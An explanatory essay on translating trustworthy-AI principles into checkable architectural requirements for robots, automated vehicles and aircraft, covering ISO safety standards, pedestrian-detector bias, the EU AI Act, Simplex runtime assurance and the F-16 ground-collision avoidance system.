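# From trustworthy-AI principles to architectural requirements for robots and autonomous vehicles

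## What has to be translated: principles, requirements and architecture

Governments and expert bodies use the term "trustworthy AI" for AI systems that meet broad principles of robustness, openness to inspection, accountability and human control. These principles cover every sort of AI system, so the same sentence about robustness applies to a program that ranks job applicants and to a lorry that steers itself. The lorry is an embodied autonomous system, meaning a machine, such as a robot, car or drone, that senses its surroundings and acts physically without a person directing each action. Whether such a machine meets a principle depends on its architecture, which is how its designers divide it into components, what they allow each component to do, and how they connect or separate the components. To apply a principle to such a machine, someone has to write architectural requirements, which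 are checkable demands on a component or on the links between components.

Two of the main lists of principles for trustworthy AI appeared within weeks of each other. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, set out seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles that largely overlap with these requirements, and by May 2024 the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU. A revision that year added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

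Nobody can test whether a machine meets a principle in this form. The OECD asks that AI systems "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable misuse "or other adverse conditions", and that they pose no unreasonable safety risk. The Commission, in its summary, asks for a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. Neither gives an engineer a distance to measure, a time limit or a pass mark, so two teams could test the same robot and reach opposite verdicts that are both consistent with the text. The vagueness is partly deliberate, since the OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and a braking distance would be irrelevant to software for job applications.

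Later documents have narrowed the gap only a little. The EU expert group turned its guidelines into a checklist in July 2020, but developers fill it in themselves. The EU's AI Act has since made robustness a legal requirement for high-risk systems. However, the European standard for assessing it, prEN 18229-2, was still in development when AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, wrote its guide to robustness.

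### From the sensor to the brake

Most robots and automated vehicles handle information in roughly the same order. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) take readings. Perception turns the readings into objects, such as a pedestrian eight metres ahead who is walking left. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, and planning picks a path and a speed. Control converts these into commands such as steering angles and brake pressure, and actuation carries out the commands through the motors and brakes.

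In a modular design, separate parts with defined interfaces do these jobs, so engineers can specify and test each part. In an end-to-end design, a single trained network maps sensor data to driving or motion commands. The network may still do something like prediction internally, but there is no interface at which to check it. A similar design in robotics is the vision-language-action model, which takes images and instructions in words and outputs robot movements. In road vehicles, the automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the entire driving task while switched on. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which its designers intend it to operate.

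A test score for a trained model usually covers one link of this chain. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses people in 1% of test images, and the camera delivers 30 images a second. If the misses are random, the machine occasionally loses sight of a pedestrian for a thirtieth of a second, then detects them again in the next image. If the misses are all of one man in a dark coat, the machine never reacts to him. Both detectors have the same score, but they differ in how their errors cluster over time and whether another component catches them.

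The physical machine also affects the model's input. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) notes that vibration can make a badly placed sensor noisy and that the windscreen's optics affect the camera behind it. The same model may therefore do worse behind a windscreen than it did on clean images. Conversely, a mediocre detector can be part of a fairly safe machine if the machine moves slowly and has a second, independent way of detecting obstacles.

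That second way is often a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system while it operates and can issue a warning, restrict the system or trigger a fallback. The fallback is what the system does when it can no longer operate normally, and the minimal risk condition is the stable state it should then reach, often a stop. In runtime assurance, a monitor hands control from a complex component to a simpler, better verified one before safety is lost. All such arrangements depend on the two components failing independently. A common-cause failure is a single fault or blind spot that defeats both. Engineers look for such failures through dependent failure analysis, which Semiconductor Engineering's glossary *ISO 26262* describes as a search for single events or causes that could invalidate the independence a safety requirement relies on.

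Some systems play no part in driving. UN vehicle rules require a recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which matters for accountability because investigators need to know what the machine was doing. The manufacturer can also have a safety management system (SMS), the processes it uses to find, reduce and track safety risks over a product's life.

### Broken parts, inadequate designs and learned errors

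Car makers were turning "safe" into requirements for parts before the AI principles existed. Three voluntary ISO standards describe much of the method, and each starts from a different question.

ISO 26262 asks what happens if a part breaks. Its subject is functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including their software. The work begins with the hazard and moves down towards the parts. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), a guide to the series, illustrates this with an airbag:

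- The hazard is that the airbag goes off when it should not.
- The safety goal is that it deploys only in a crash that calls for it.
- The functional safety concept, which describes what the system must do to meet the goal, can include a redundant function for detecting a collision.
- The technical safety concept, which describes how hardware and software will do it, can specify two independent accelerometers pointing in different directions and two independent firing circuits. The igniter fires only if both circuits close.

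In this way, a statement about unwanted deployment leads to a requirement for a second accelerometer. Each safety goal also has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, which sets how strict the development work must be. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how likely people are to be in a situation where it can occur, and whether those involved could still control the outcome. ISO is revising the series, and a twelve-week ballot on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* opened on 14 October 2026.

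ISO 26262 does not cover nominal performance, meaning how well the system does its job when nothing has broken. That omission matters little for a heater or a window motor, but it is significant for a machine that steers by camera, which can do something dangerous even when every part works.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though no hardware or software has failed. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard on a motorway. The cause is a performance insufficiency, here poor classification, activated by a circumstance on the road that ISO calls a triggering condition. The insufficiency can also lie in the specification. If it leaves an uncommon road sign off the list of signs to handle, the system will fail to handle that sign even when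 it is built as specified.

The remedy is to look for such weaknesses and triggering conditions, change the design or restrict its use, and then show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. ISO leaves the criterion to the developer. Its example is a rate of one accident per X km, where the developer sets X from traffic statistics. Both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 rely on a definition of unreasonable risk that refers to "valid societal moral concepts", so the engineering standards also depend on an ethical judgement. Unlike the AI principles, they require the developer to write down a number or a reasoned criterion that other people can dispute.

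The third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, deals with errors by learned components. It adapts the other two to the AI elements of a vehicle, chiefly machine learning. It partly overlaps with ISO 21448, which already covers the insufficiencies of AI algorithms. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no pass mark for neural networks. ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly, so "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Each project has to make its own argument for the safety of its AI elements. For a whole system, engineers call this a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

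ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves hazard analysis to the people responsible for the whole vehicle. This seems right. A machine-learning team cannot tell from its test images how long a detector may lose a pedestrian before someone gets hurt, because the answer depends on the vehicle's speed, brakes and other sensors. The team needs a limit set at the vehicle level, from which it can work out requirements for the network and its training data.

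### A delivery robot with a dirty camera

A small machine shows how such a figure comes about. Take a robot that carries groceries along the pavement at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and can brake at 1.5 m/s². The numbers are illustrative. With speed v and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m.

Now mud splashes onto the lens, and the camera shows obstacles reliably only up to 1 m ahead. Something could be standing just beyond that. If the robot is to stop within the metre that its camera still covers, it has 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 m to spare before the brakes must act, and at 1.5 m/s it covers 0.25 m in about 0.17 seconds. For a reliable view of d metres, the time available is

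t = d/v − v/2a.

The principle "the robot should be robust" has become a requirement that the lens monitor and brake together detect a loss of view and begin braking within 0.17 seconds. A tester can splash the lens, time the response and fail the robot if it takes longer.

This limit on the response to dirt also constrains other parts of the robot, including the camera's frame rate. If the camera takes ten images a second and the monitor requires three bad ones in a row, so that the robot doesn't stop for every raindrop, 0.2 seconds pass between the first bad image and the third. The robot has then exceeded the limit before the brake receives a signal. At 30 images a second, the same rule takes up to 0.1 seconds, including the wait for the first bad image, which leaves about 0.07 seconds for computing, sending the command and engaging the brake.

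ISO 26262 calls a limit of this kind the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The term covers electrical and electronic faults, so mud is closer to ISO 21448, which mentions a sensor blocked by ice. Even in the car industry, the interval is less exact than it looks. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, report that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement for when the hazard begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as proximity and relative speed, but someone still has to choose the score that marks the start of the hazard. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 calls for dividing the interval among components but gives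 very little guidance on how to do it.

The 0.17 seconds also depend on assumptions that no principle supplied. Changing one at a time gives quite different machines:

| Design or condition | Speed | Braking | Reliable view | Stopping distance | Time to detect and begin braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 1 m | 0.75 m | 0.17 s |
| Monitor reacts earlier, at 2 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 2 m | 0.75 m | 0.83 s |
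| Robot travels at half speed | 0.75 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 1 m | 0.19 m | 1.08 s |
| Slippery pavement | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 1 m | 1.13 m | none |

On the slippery pavement no monitor is fast enough, because the robot needs more than a metre to stop even if it brakes at once. The designer can keep the robot indoors on such days (a restriction of the operational design domain), slow it down, or have the monitor react while the camera still covers 2 m. Reacting earlier would probably cause more needless stops. The principle of robustness doesn't help the designer choose among these options, although the choice matters to a company that delivers groceries.

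The word "reliably" also needs defining. It could mean 99 times in 100 or 9,999 in 10,000, and the requirement could apply only to adults or also to kerbs, small dogs and white canes. The calculation also treats the obstacle as stationary. The robot takes a second to stop from 1.5 m/s, and a child running towards it at 2 m/s covers two metres in that time. Somebody has to decide whether the requirement extends to the child, or whether it is enough for the robot to be braking already when the child reaches it.

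All three ISO documents apply to series-production road vehicles, so a pavement robot is formally outside their scope, although its designers can use their method.

The hardest choice may be where to stop. On a wide pavement, standing still is a reasonable minimal risk condition, at least until a wheelchair user needs to get past. It is a bad one halfway across a road, where the robot should probably finish crossing and then stop. To do that, it has to drive several more metres after the monitor has detected that its camera is unfit, so it needs a second sensor. If that sensor is behind the same muddy cover as the camera, the robot has a common-cause failure.

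## The European Union's seven requirements applied to automated vehicles

*Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Fernández Llorca and Gómez, 2021) tries to apply all seven EU requirements to cars. Fernández Llorca and Gómez both work at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, and knew of no earlier attempt.

The two researchers started from the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a checklist that the EU expert group published in 2020. By their numbering, it splits the seven requirements into 70 criteria, 22 of them on robustness. Some criteria, such as a stop button or a tested fallback plan, are already close to engineering specifications, while others, such as harm to democracy, are far from it. For each criterion, they reviewed the research on vehicles and rated its urgency, from critical in the short term to relevant in the long term.

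They also divided the vehicle into five layers. Scene understanding (perception and prediction together), path planning and control run in sequence from the sensors to the brakes. Localisation finds the vehicle's position on a detailed map to within a few centimetres, and user interaction covers communication with people inside and around the vehicle.

An assessor could put all 70 criteria to each layer in turn. Fernández Llorca and Gómez considered this but chose to assess the vehicle as a whole, partly because that was more feasible. They go layer by layer mainly for accuracy and explanations. The study therefore contains many demands on "the vehicle" and few on a particular component, although a designer can usually work out which component would have to meet them:

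| Requirement | Concrete demand on the vehicle | Component that carries it | Maturity, as Fernández Llorca and Gómez judged it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Monitor the driver's attention, and request a takeover by sound, light or vibration | User interaction, including cameras facing the driver | Much research on people inside the vehicle, far less on those outside |
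| Technical robustness and safety | Reach a minimal risk condition after a failure; never let a model learn while driving | All layers, especially path planning and control | Many accuracy measures for single layers; tests of fallback plans in their infancy |
| Privacy and data governance | Process images of passers-by without storing them, or replace faces and number plates with synthetic ones | Cameras, data storage, radio links | Blurring is common; methods that keep useful details such as gaze are recent |
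| Transparency | Log sensor inputs, internal states and outputs; show people outside that no human is driving | Recorder, external displays | Tracing software is already hard in ordinary cars; for machine learning it is an open research question |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Give all road users the same level of safety | Scene understanding, path planning | Preliminary studies, all on pedestrians |
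| Societal and environmental well-being | Choose speeds and accelerations that save energy | Path planning, control | Estimates too uncertain to settle whether the net effect is good or bad |
| Accountability | Give independent auditors enough detail to examine algorithms, data and design | Recorder, the manufacturer's development files | Few people yet have the expertise to audit |

The oversight required changes with the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2 the driver supervises constantly, and at Level 3 the driver must take over when the system asks. At Levels 4 and 5 the system does not rely on a human to take over, so the people inside are passengers. They can choose a destination or request a stop, but Fernández Llorca and Gómez found no clear protocol for how they should exercise control. A pedestrian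 may have more influence over such a car than its passengers do, because anyone who steps off the kerb can make it brake. People who know the car will always stop could abuse this.

The environmental requirement is the hardest of the seven to translate into architectural requirements. The study cites estimates that economical driving could cut fuel use by up to 20% and that a roof-mounted sensor platform could raise it by up to 25%. Designers can act on both effects. However, most of the research it reviews also predicts that automation will increase the distance vehicles travel, and no component of a car can limit how often people choose to use it.

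Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2025) conceded in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, a follow-up with a larger group of experts, that the early analysis was too broad to cover some requirements in enough detail. They concentrated on cybersecurity, transparency, robustness and fairness.

### Equal protection for pedestrians

For fairness, Fernández Llorca and Gómez ask that an automated vehicle maintain the same level of safety for everyone, which can mean treating people differently. A child at the kerb is more likely to run into the road than an adult, so the car should slow down for the child even if it would keep its speed for the adult. They don't start from whom a car should hit when it can't avoid a collision, which has been the subject of much of the public debate. Such dilemmas are extremely rare in traffic, and a car that weighed lives by age or sex would discriminate.

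To do that, it has to detect the child. In 2021 there was little evidence on whether detectors work equally well for different people. Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite two studies from 2019. Brandao found that pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults, and women more often than men. Wilson and colleagues found that object detectors were less precise for people with darker skin.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran a much larger test. They took eight trained detectors that researchers commonly use, four for objects in general and four specifically for pedestrians, and ran them on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians as male or female and as child or adult, with a third to settle disagreements. One of the datasets, from the United States, already had labels for skin tone. The researchers counted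 a pedestrian as detected if the detector's box overlapped the true one by more than half, measured as the shared area divided by the total area that the two boxes cover. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians whom the detector fails to find:

miss rate = missed pedestrians / (detected pedestrians + missed pedestrians).

Averaged over the eight detectors, the miss rates were as follows:

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
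|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The detection gap between children and adults is about 20 percentage points, and all eight detectors showed it. The difference between women and men was negligible by day but statistically significant at night. On average there was no significant difference by skin tone. Three of the general detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, so the result does not simply confirm the earlier study. The age finding is the most convincing, although only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, and only about 70 of those were in night images.

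These are not collision rates. The test used single images and research models, some of which missed more than a third of adults, while a car takes many images a second and may also have radar and lidar. But children seem to be missed more often largely because they are small, and their size doesn't change from one image to the next. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tend to occupy small areas of the image.

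A maximum miss rate for each group, at a stated distance and in stated light, would make more sense than a requirement for equal miss rates. Among the individual detectors, CSP had the smallest gap between children and adults, but it missed 50% of children and 38% of adults. Faster R-CNN missed 26% of children and 5% of adults. A rule that limited only the gap would favour CSP, even though it is worse for both groups.

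The distance matters because of the brakes. Suppose a detector needs a person to reach a certain height in the image. Apparent height is proportional to real height divided by distance, so a child 1.05 m tall looks as tall at 36 m as an adult of 1.75 m does at 60 m. Suppose also that the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, its stopping distance in metres is

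0.5v + v²/12.

A car that has to stop within 60 m can travel at up to 24 m/s (86 km/h), but the limit falls to 18 m/s (65 km/h) if it has to stop within 36 m. A car that sets its speed based on detecting the adult at 60 m, and first detects the child at 36 m, would still be travelling at about 61 km/h when it reached the child.

In this example, slowing down after detecting a child is too late. The path planner has to apply the lower limit wherever children might appear, or the designer has to fit a sharper camera or another kind of sensor. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how "the same level of safety" can become a requirement for the planner, the camera or the operational design domain, which a tester can check with a child-sized dummy.

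Characteristics other than age, sex and skin tone also matter. Li and colleagues included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible, so that the labels would be reliable. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines pose and occlusion, meaning how a person is standing or moving and how much of the body is hidden. Fernández Llorca and Gómez also mention cyclists, motorcyclists and wheelchair users, for whom a detector's average score may be just as uninformative.

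### Why the translation stalls

Requirements engineering means finding out what a system has to do for its users and deriving further requirements from that. Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2023) argue that dealing with ethical issues early in development can save effort later, when a team has to verify that the system complies with ethical standards. For example, a team that discovers the problem of the child at 36 m after choosing its cameras may have to choose them again. But the early stage needs settled terms and measures, and many of these don't exist for automated vehicles.

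Terms for these vehicles vary. Fernández Llorca and Gómez propose "assisted" for Levels 1 and 2, "automated" for Level 3 and "autonomous" for Levels 4 and 5. EU vehicle law calls Levels 4 and 5 "fully automated", and many people use "self-driving" for all of these levels. A requirement that "automated vehicles" monitor their drivers makes sense at Level 3 but not for an empty robotaxi. Terms for transparency also vary. Many researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, while others treat interpretability as a precondition for explainability.

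Some of the most important demands lack measures. SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition contains no test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Fernández Llorca and Gómez found fairly solid measures of how people interact with the vehicle only for takeover requests, mostly the driver's reaction time. Researchers usually measure a person's sense of control by questionnaire, but people can feel more in control than they are. There is also no agreed safety target for the vehicle as a whole. In studies of what consumers would accept, the level ranges from 75–90% safer than the average driver to a hundred times safer. Fernández Llorca and Gómez suggest that people might accept a much smaller improvement, because even 10% could save hundreds of thousands of lives. Choosing a target is a political judgement as well as a technical one.

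The requirements also conflict. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the car brakes. Raising this threshold reduces unnecessary braking, which may cause a driver behind to run into the car, but it also makes the car miss more pedestrians. Fernández Llorca and Gómez rightly describe setting the threshold as a policy decision. However, the trade-off applies to a single detector, and adding a second sensor that makes different mistakes can reduce both kinds of error.

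Privacy and fairness are hard to reconcile. Testing whether a detector misses children or people with darker skin requires keeping pictures of them and labelling their age and skin tone. Blurring faces and bodies protects passers-by, but it removes these details and can make the images less useful for training pedestrian detectors. Replacing real faces with synthetic ones that preserve age, skin tone and gaze direction might solve this problem. Until that works reliably, a developer who collects as little data as possible may be unable to show that the car protects people equally.

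Audits raise a similar problem, because an outside auditor needs detailed information that the manufacturer wants to keep secret. The two authors recommend that developers acknowledge such trade-offs and assess the risk each poses to ethical principles. They don't offer a general rule for deciding which principle should take priority.

Some supposed conflicts may be weaker than they look. Fernández Llorca and Gómez report that explanations can help developers find a model's defects and so improve it, although researchers once assumed that a more transparent model would perform worse. Li and colleagues question the belief that fairness reduces accuracy, since the detectors had both lower miss rates and a smaller gap between women and men in daylight. This is only modest evidence, because a designer can ensure daylight only by restricting the car to daytime driving.

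### How the AI Act reaches cars and machines

In the Joint Research Centre's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Fernández Llorca and Gómez proposed incorporating the requirements into the law on type-approval, in which an authority checks a type of vehicle, partly under UN rules, before the manufacturer may sell it. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes much the same approach.

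The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They do not cover environmental well-being, and fairness has no heading of its own. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it is a safety component of a product covered by other EU laws, including the regulations on vehicle approval and vehicle safety.

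The AI Act affects cars indirectly. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that the Commission has to bring the Act's high-risk requirements into the detailed rules under vehicle law when it adopts or amends those rules. The Act itself does not set an acceptable miss rate for detecting children, and the vehicle rules will do so only if the Commission includes a figure or a test.

The requirements apply only to safety components, a term that EU laws define in different ways. Under the AI Act, a safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The EU's Machinery Regulation adds that the product must be able to function without it, as a lift can run without the device that stops it falling. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that this condition suits automated vehicles poorly, because someone may die if pedestrian detection fails,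 but the car can't drive itself without it. Under the machinery definition, the most dangerous parts of the car might therefore not count as safety components. The AI Act's definition avoids this problem, but a car has more than 30,000 parts and a growing number of AI systems, and the researchers want lawmakers to specify which of these it covers.

The EU amended the Act in 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postpones the deadline for the uses in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and a second high-risk deadline to August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its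 research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The date of the next change to the type-approval rules probably matters more to car makers, since the requirements reach them through those rules.

The amendments made a larger change for machinery, which includes many industrial robots. The high-risk requirements were due to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, but Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in the opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the amendments ended this. The Commission now has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. This arrangement is similar to the one for cars. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create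 protections the law doesn't guarantee.

Ståhl and Romani illustrate the gap with a forklift truck whose AI is supposed to brake for people. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system doesn't recognise them, and the truck doesn't brake. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could take such a brake out of the high-risk category. The existing machinery definition may already cause trouble for more automated trucks. A forklift with a human driver can work without the AI brake, so the brake can count as a safety component. A driverless forklift may be unable to move without the system that detects people, so that system might not count.

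## Aircraft that switch to a simpler controller: runtime assurance

The AI brake on a forklift with a human driver is a complicated component that guards a person. Aircraft engineers often want the reverse, a simple component that guards a complicated one, because they can verify the simple one thoroughly. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* presents the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw's dissertation (2008), which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

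*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose a team has proved that a slow sorting program is always correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. The team can still use the fast program with some safeguards. A small verified routine lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. The routine then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list, and a timer limits how long the fast program may run. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, and would be even if a person sorting by hand replaced the fast program.

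Sorting is an easy case, since anyone can recognise an unsorted list. There is often no such test for a steering command. Sha's solution is to check the consequences of the command instead. The machine may carry out a command of unknown quality as long as the simple controller could still rescue it afterwards. In each control period, which may last a fraction of a second, the system works as follows:

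1. The complex controller proposes a command. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to verify it.
2. The monitor works out what state the command would put the machine in.
3. If the simple controller could recover from that state, the switching logic passes the command on to the motors or control surfaces.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.
5. Once the machine is safe and stable again, the switching logic can return control to the complex controller.

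Some designs never return control to the more complex controller, but *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) makes returning it one of the switching logic's two tasks. The condition for returning should be stricter than the condition for switching away, or control may alternate between the two controllers many times a second.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller uses sophisticated software that Boeing wrote for the aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws developed for the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. This arrangement works if the normal controller keeps the aircraft in conditions where the secondary controller can stabilise it.

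For the guarantee to hold, faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switch, and the simple controller must run on time and work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. These are architectural requirements. A tester can check the timing, for example, by crashing the complex software on purpose and measuring how long the simple controller takes to respond. The burden of proof moves from the complex software to the simple controller and the switch because, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes, the system is guaranteed to stay safe only if both execute correctly.

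### How late the switch can be

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints. The recoverable states are a subset of the admissible ones. From any recoverable state, the simple controller can keep the machine within that subset indefinitely, so it never reaches an inadmissible state. A drone flying at full speed towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash.

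Take a drone flying at v = 10 m/s towards a wall, with a simple controller that does nothing but brake at a = 5 m/s². By the same formula as for the delivery robot, its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m.

At this speed, the edge of the recoverable set is 10 m from the wall. If the monitor and the switch together take t = 0.3 seconds, the drone covers another 3 m before the brakes act, so the monitor has to react at

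v² / 2a + vt = 10 + 3 = 13 m.

This is an example of the common technique of shrinking the recoverable set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts.

The 13 m figure assumes that the drone holds its speed during the 0.3-second delay, but the complex controller is unverified and might make it accelerate. If the drone accelerates at 5 m/s², it travels 3.2 m during the delay, reaches 11.5 m/s and then needs 13.2 m to stop, so the monitor would have to react at about 16.5 m. Alternatively, the designer can add a speed limiter that the complex controller can't override, which makes 13 m correct again.

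With a perfect sensor, 13 m would be the best threshold. Real sensors have errors, and these force a choice between missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose the drone has the speed limiter, and that its distance sensor has an error that stays the same during one approach to a wall but varies between approaches, with a standard deviation of 1 m. When the navigation software works, it begins braking at 5 m/s² somewhere between 13 and 23 m from the wall, with every distance equally likely. A missed danger is an approach on which the software fails to brake and the monitor reacts too late. A false alarm is one on which the monitor takes over although the software would have stopped the drone. The thresholds below apply at 10 m/s and fall as the drone slows down:

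| Threshold at 10 m/s | Missed dangers, as a share of approaches on which the software fails | False alarms, as a share of approaches on which it works |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 84% | 0.8% |
| 13 m | 50% | 4% |
| 14 m | 16% | 11% |
| 15 m | 2.3% | 20% |
| 16 m | 0.13% | 30% |

Some missed dangers are worse than others. If the monitor reacts when the drone is really 12 m away, the drone still has 9 m to brake and hits the wall at about 3 m/s. False alarms can also greatly outnumber rescues. If the software fails on one approach in a thousand, a threshold of 16 m causes about 300 needless stops for every necessary one, and the operator may well switch the monitor off. A better sensor reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. If the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.25 m, a threshold of 13.75 m misses 0.13% of dangers and causes false alarms on about 7.5% of approaches.

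Engineers can calculate the recoverable set by hand for a drone and a wall, but this is much harder for a machine with many interacting variables, such as an aircraft's speed, pitch and roll. If the simple controller is linear, they can describe the set by an inequality, xᵀPx < 1, where the vector x lists how far each variable is from its target and the matrix P depends on the controller. The inequality defines an ellipsoid, and the complex controller can do anything that keeps the machine inside it. The ellipsoid can be smaller than the true recoverable set, which makes the switch happen earlier than necessary and reduces performance. If it extends beyond the true set, the guarantee is false. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that how well engineers can describe the recoverable region still limits the switching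 logic they can derive.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts designers who verify the backup controller in advance with those who assume nothing about it. The latter have the machine compute a safe trajectory during operation, to which it can revert at any time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take this second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their system checks sequences of commands while the machine runs, and if it can't confirm that a new sequence is safe, it falls back on one that it has already found safe. They proved that the architecture is safe and tried it on simulated groups of F-16s flown by neural networks. The aircraft didn't collide, although the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. With this approach, the backup controller doesn't have to be verified in advance, but the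 runtime check has to be correct and fast enough, and it needs an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The clearest success of this approach in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots by preventing fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the US Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. In many of them, the aircraft is working properly, but the pilot has fainted in a tight turn, become disoriented or concentrated too long on a target.

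Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its position and performance and compares it with a digital terrain map. If a collision is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond to a prompt, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can also override the system. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the unverified controller and the automatic pull-up is the simple one. Sha similarly compares the unverified controller to a hospital patient who controls a morphine pump. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, but the pump as a whole still has to be safe.

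*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the US Air Force, describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. The instructor was calling "recover" over the radio and thought the student had less than four seconds to live, but the system pulled the aircraft up.

The same article lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because F-16 pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up whenever they approached a hill would make low-level missions impossible. This order favours a late threshold, which reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing a danger. Lockheed Martin describes the pull-up as beginning at the last instant. The aircraft can wait that long because it has precise navigation,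 a terrain map and a well-understood pull-up manoeuvre, much as a better sensor lets the drone wait longer.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) finished testing the system in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and representative of real use, the failure rate would be below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. They were planned tests, so the rate in service could differ. The system entered service on the F-16 in late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, presumably because its figure is more recent. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in crashes of this type.

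The saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies. They don't give a rate of missed dangers, which would require counting the crashes that happened anyway, or a rate of false alarms. The programme's history shows why rates matter. The Air Force halted it in the 1990s, and according to Shapiro, a later reviewer, Colonel Pete Mapes, found that the accident data behind the decision lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots being incapacitated or reacting too slowly, rather than from combat or mechanical faults.

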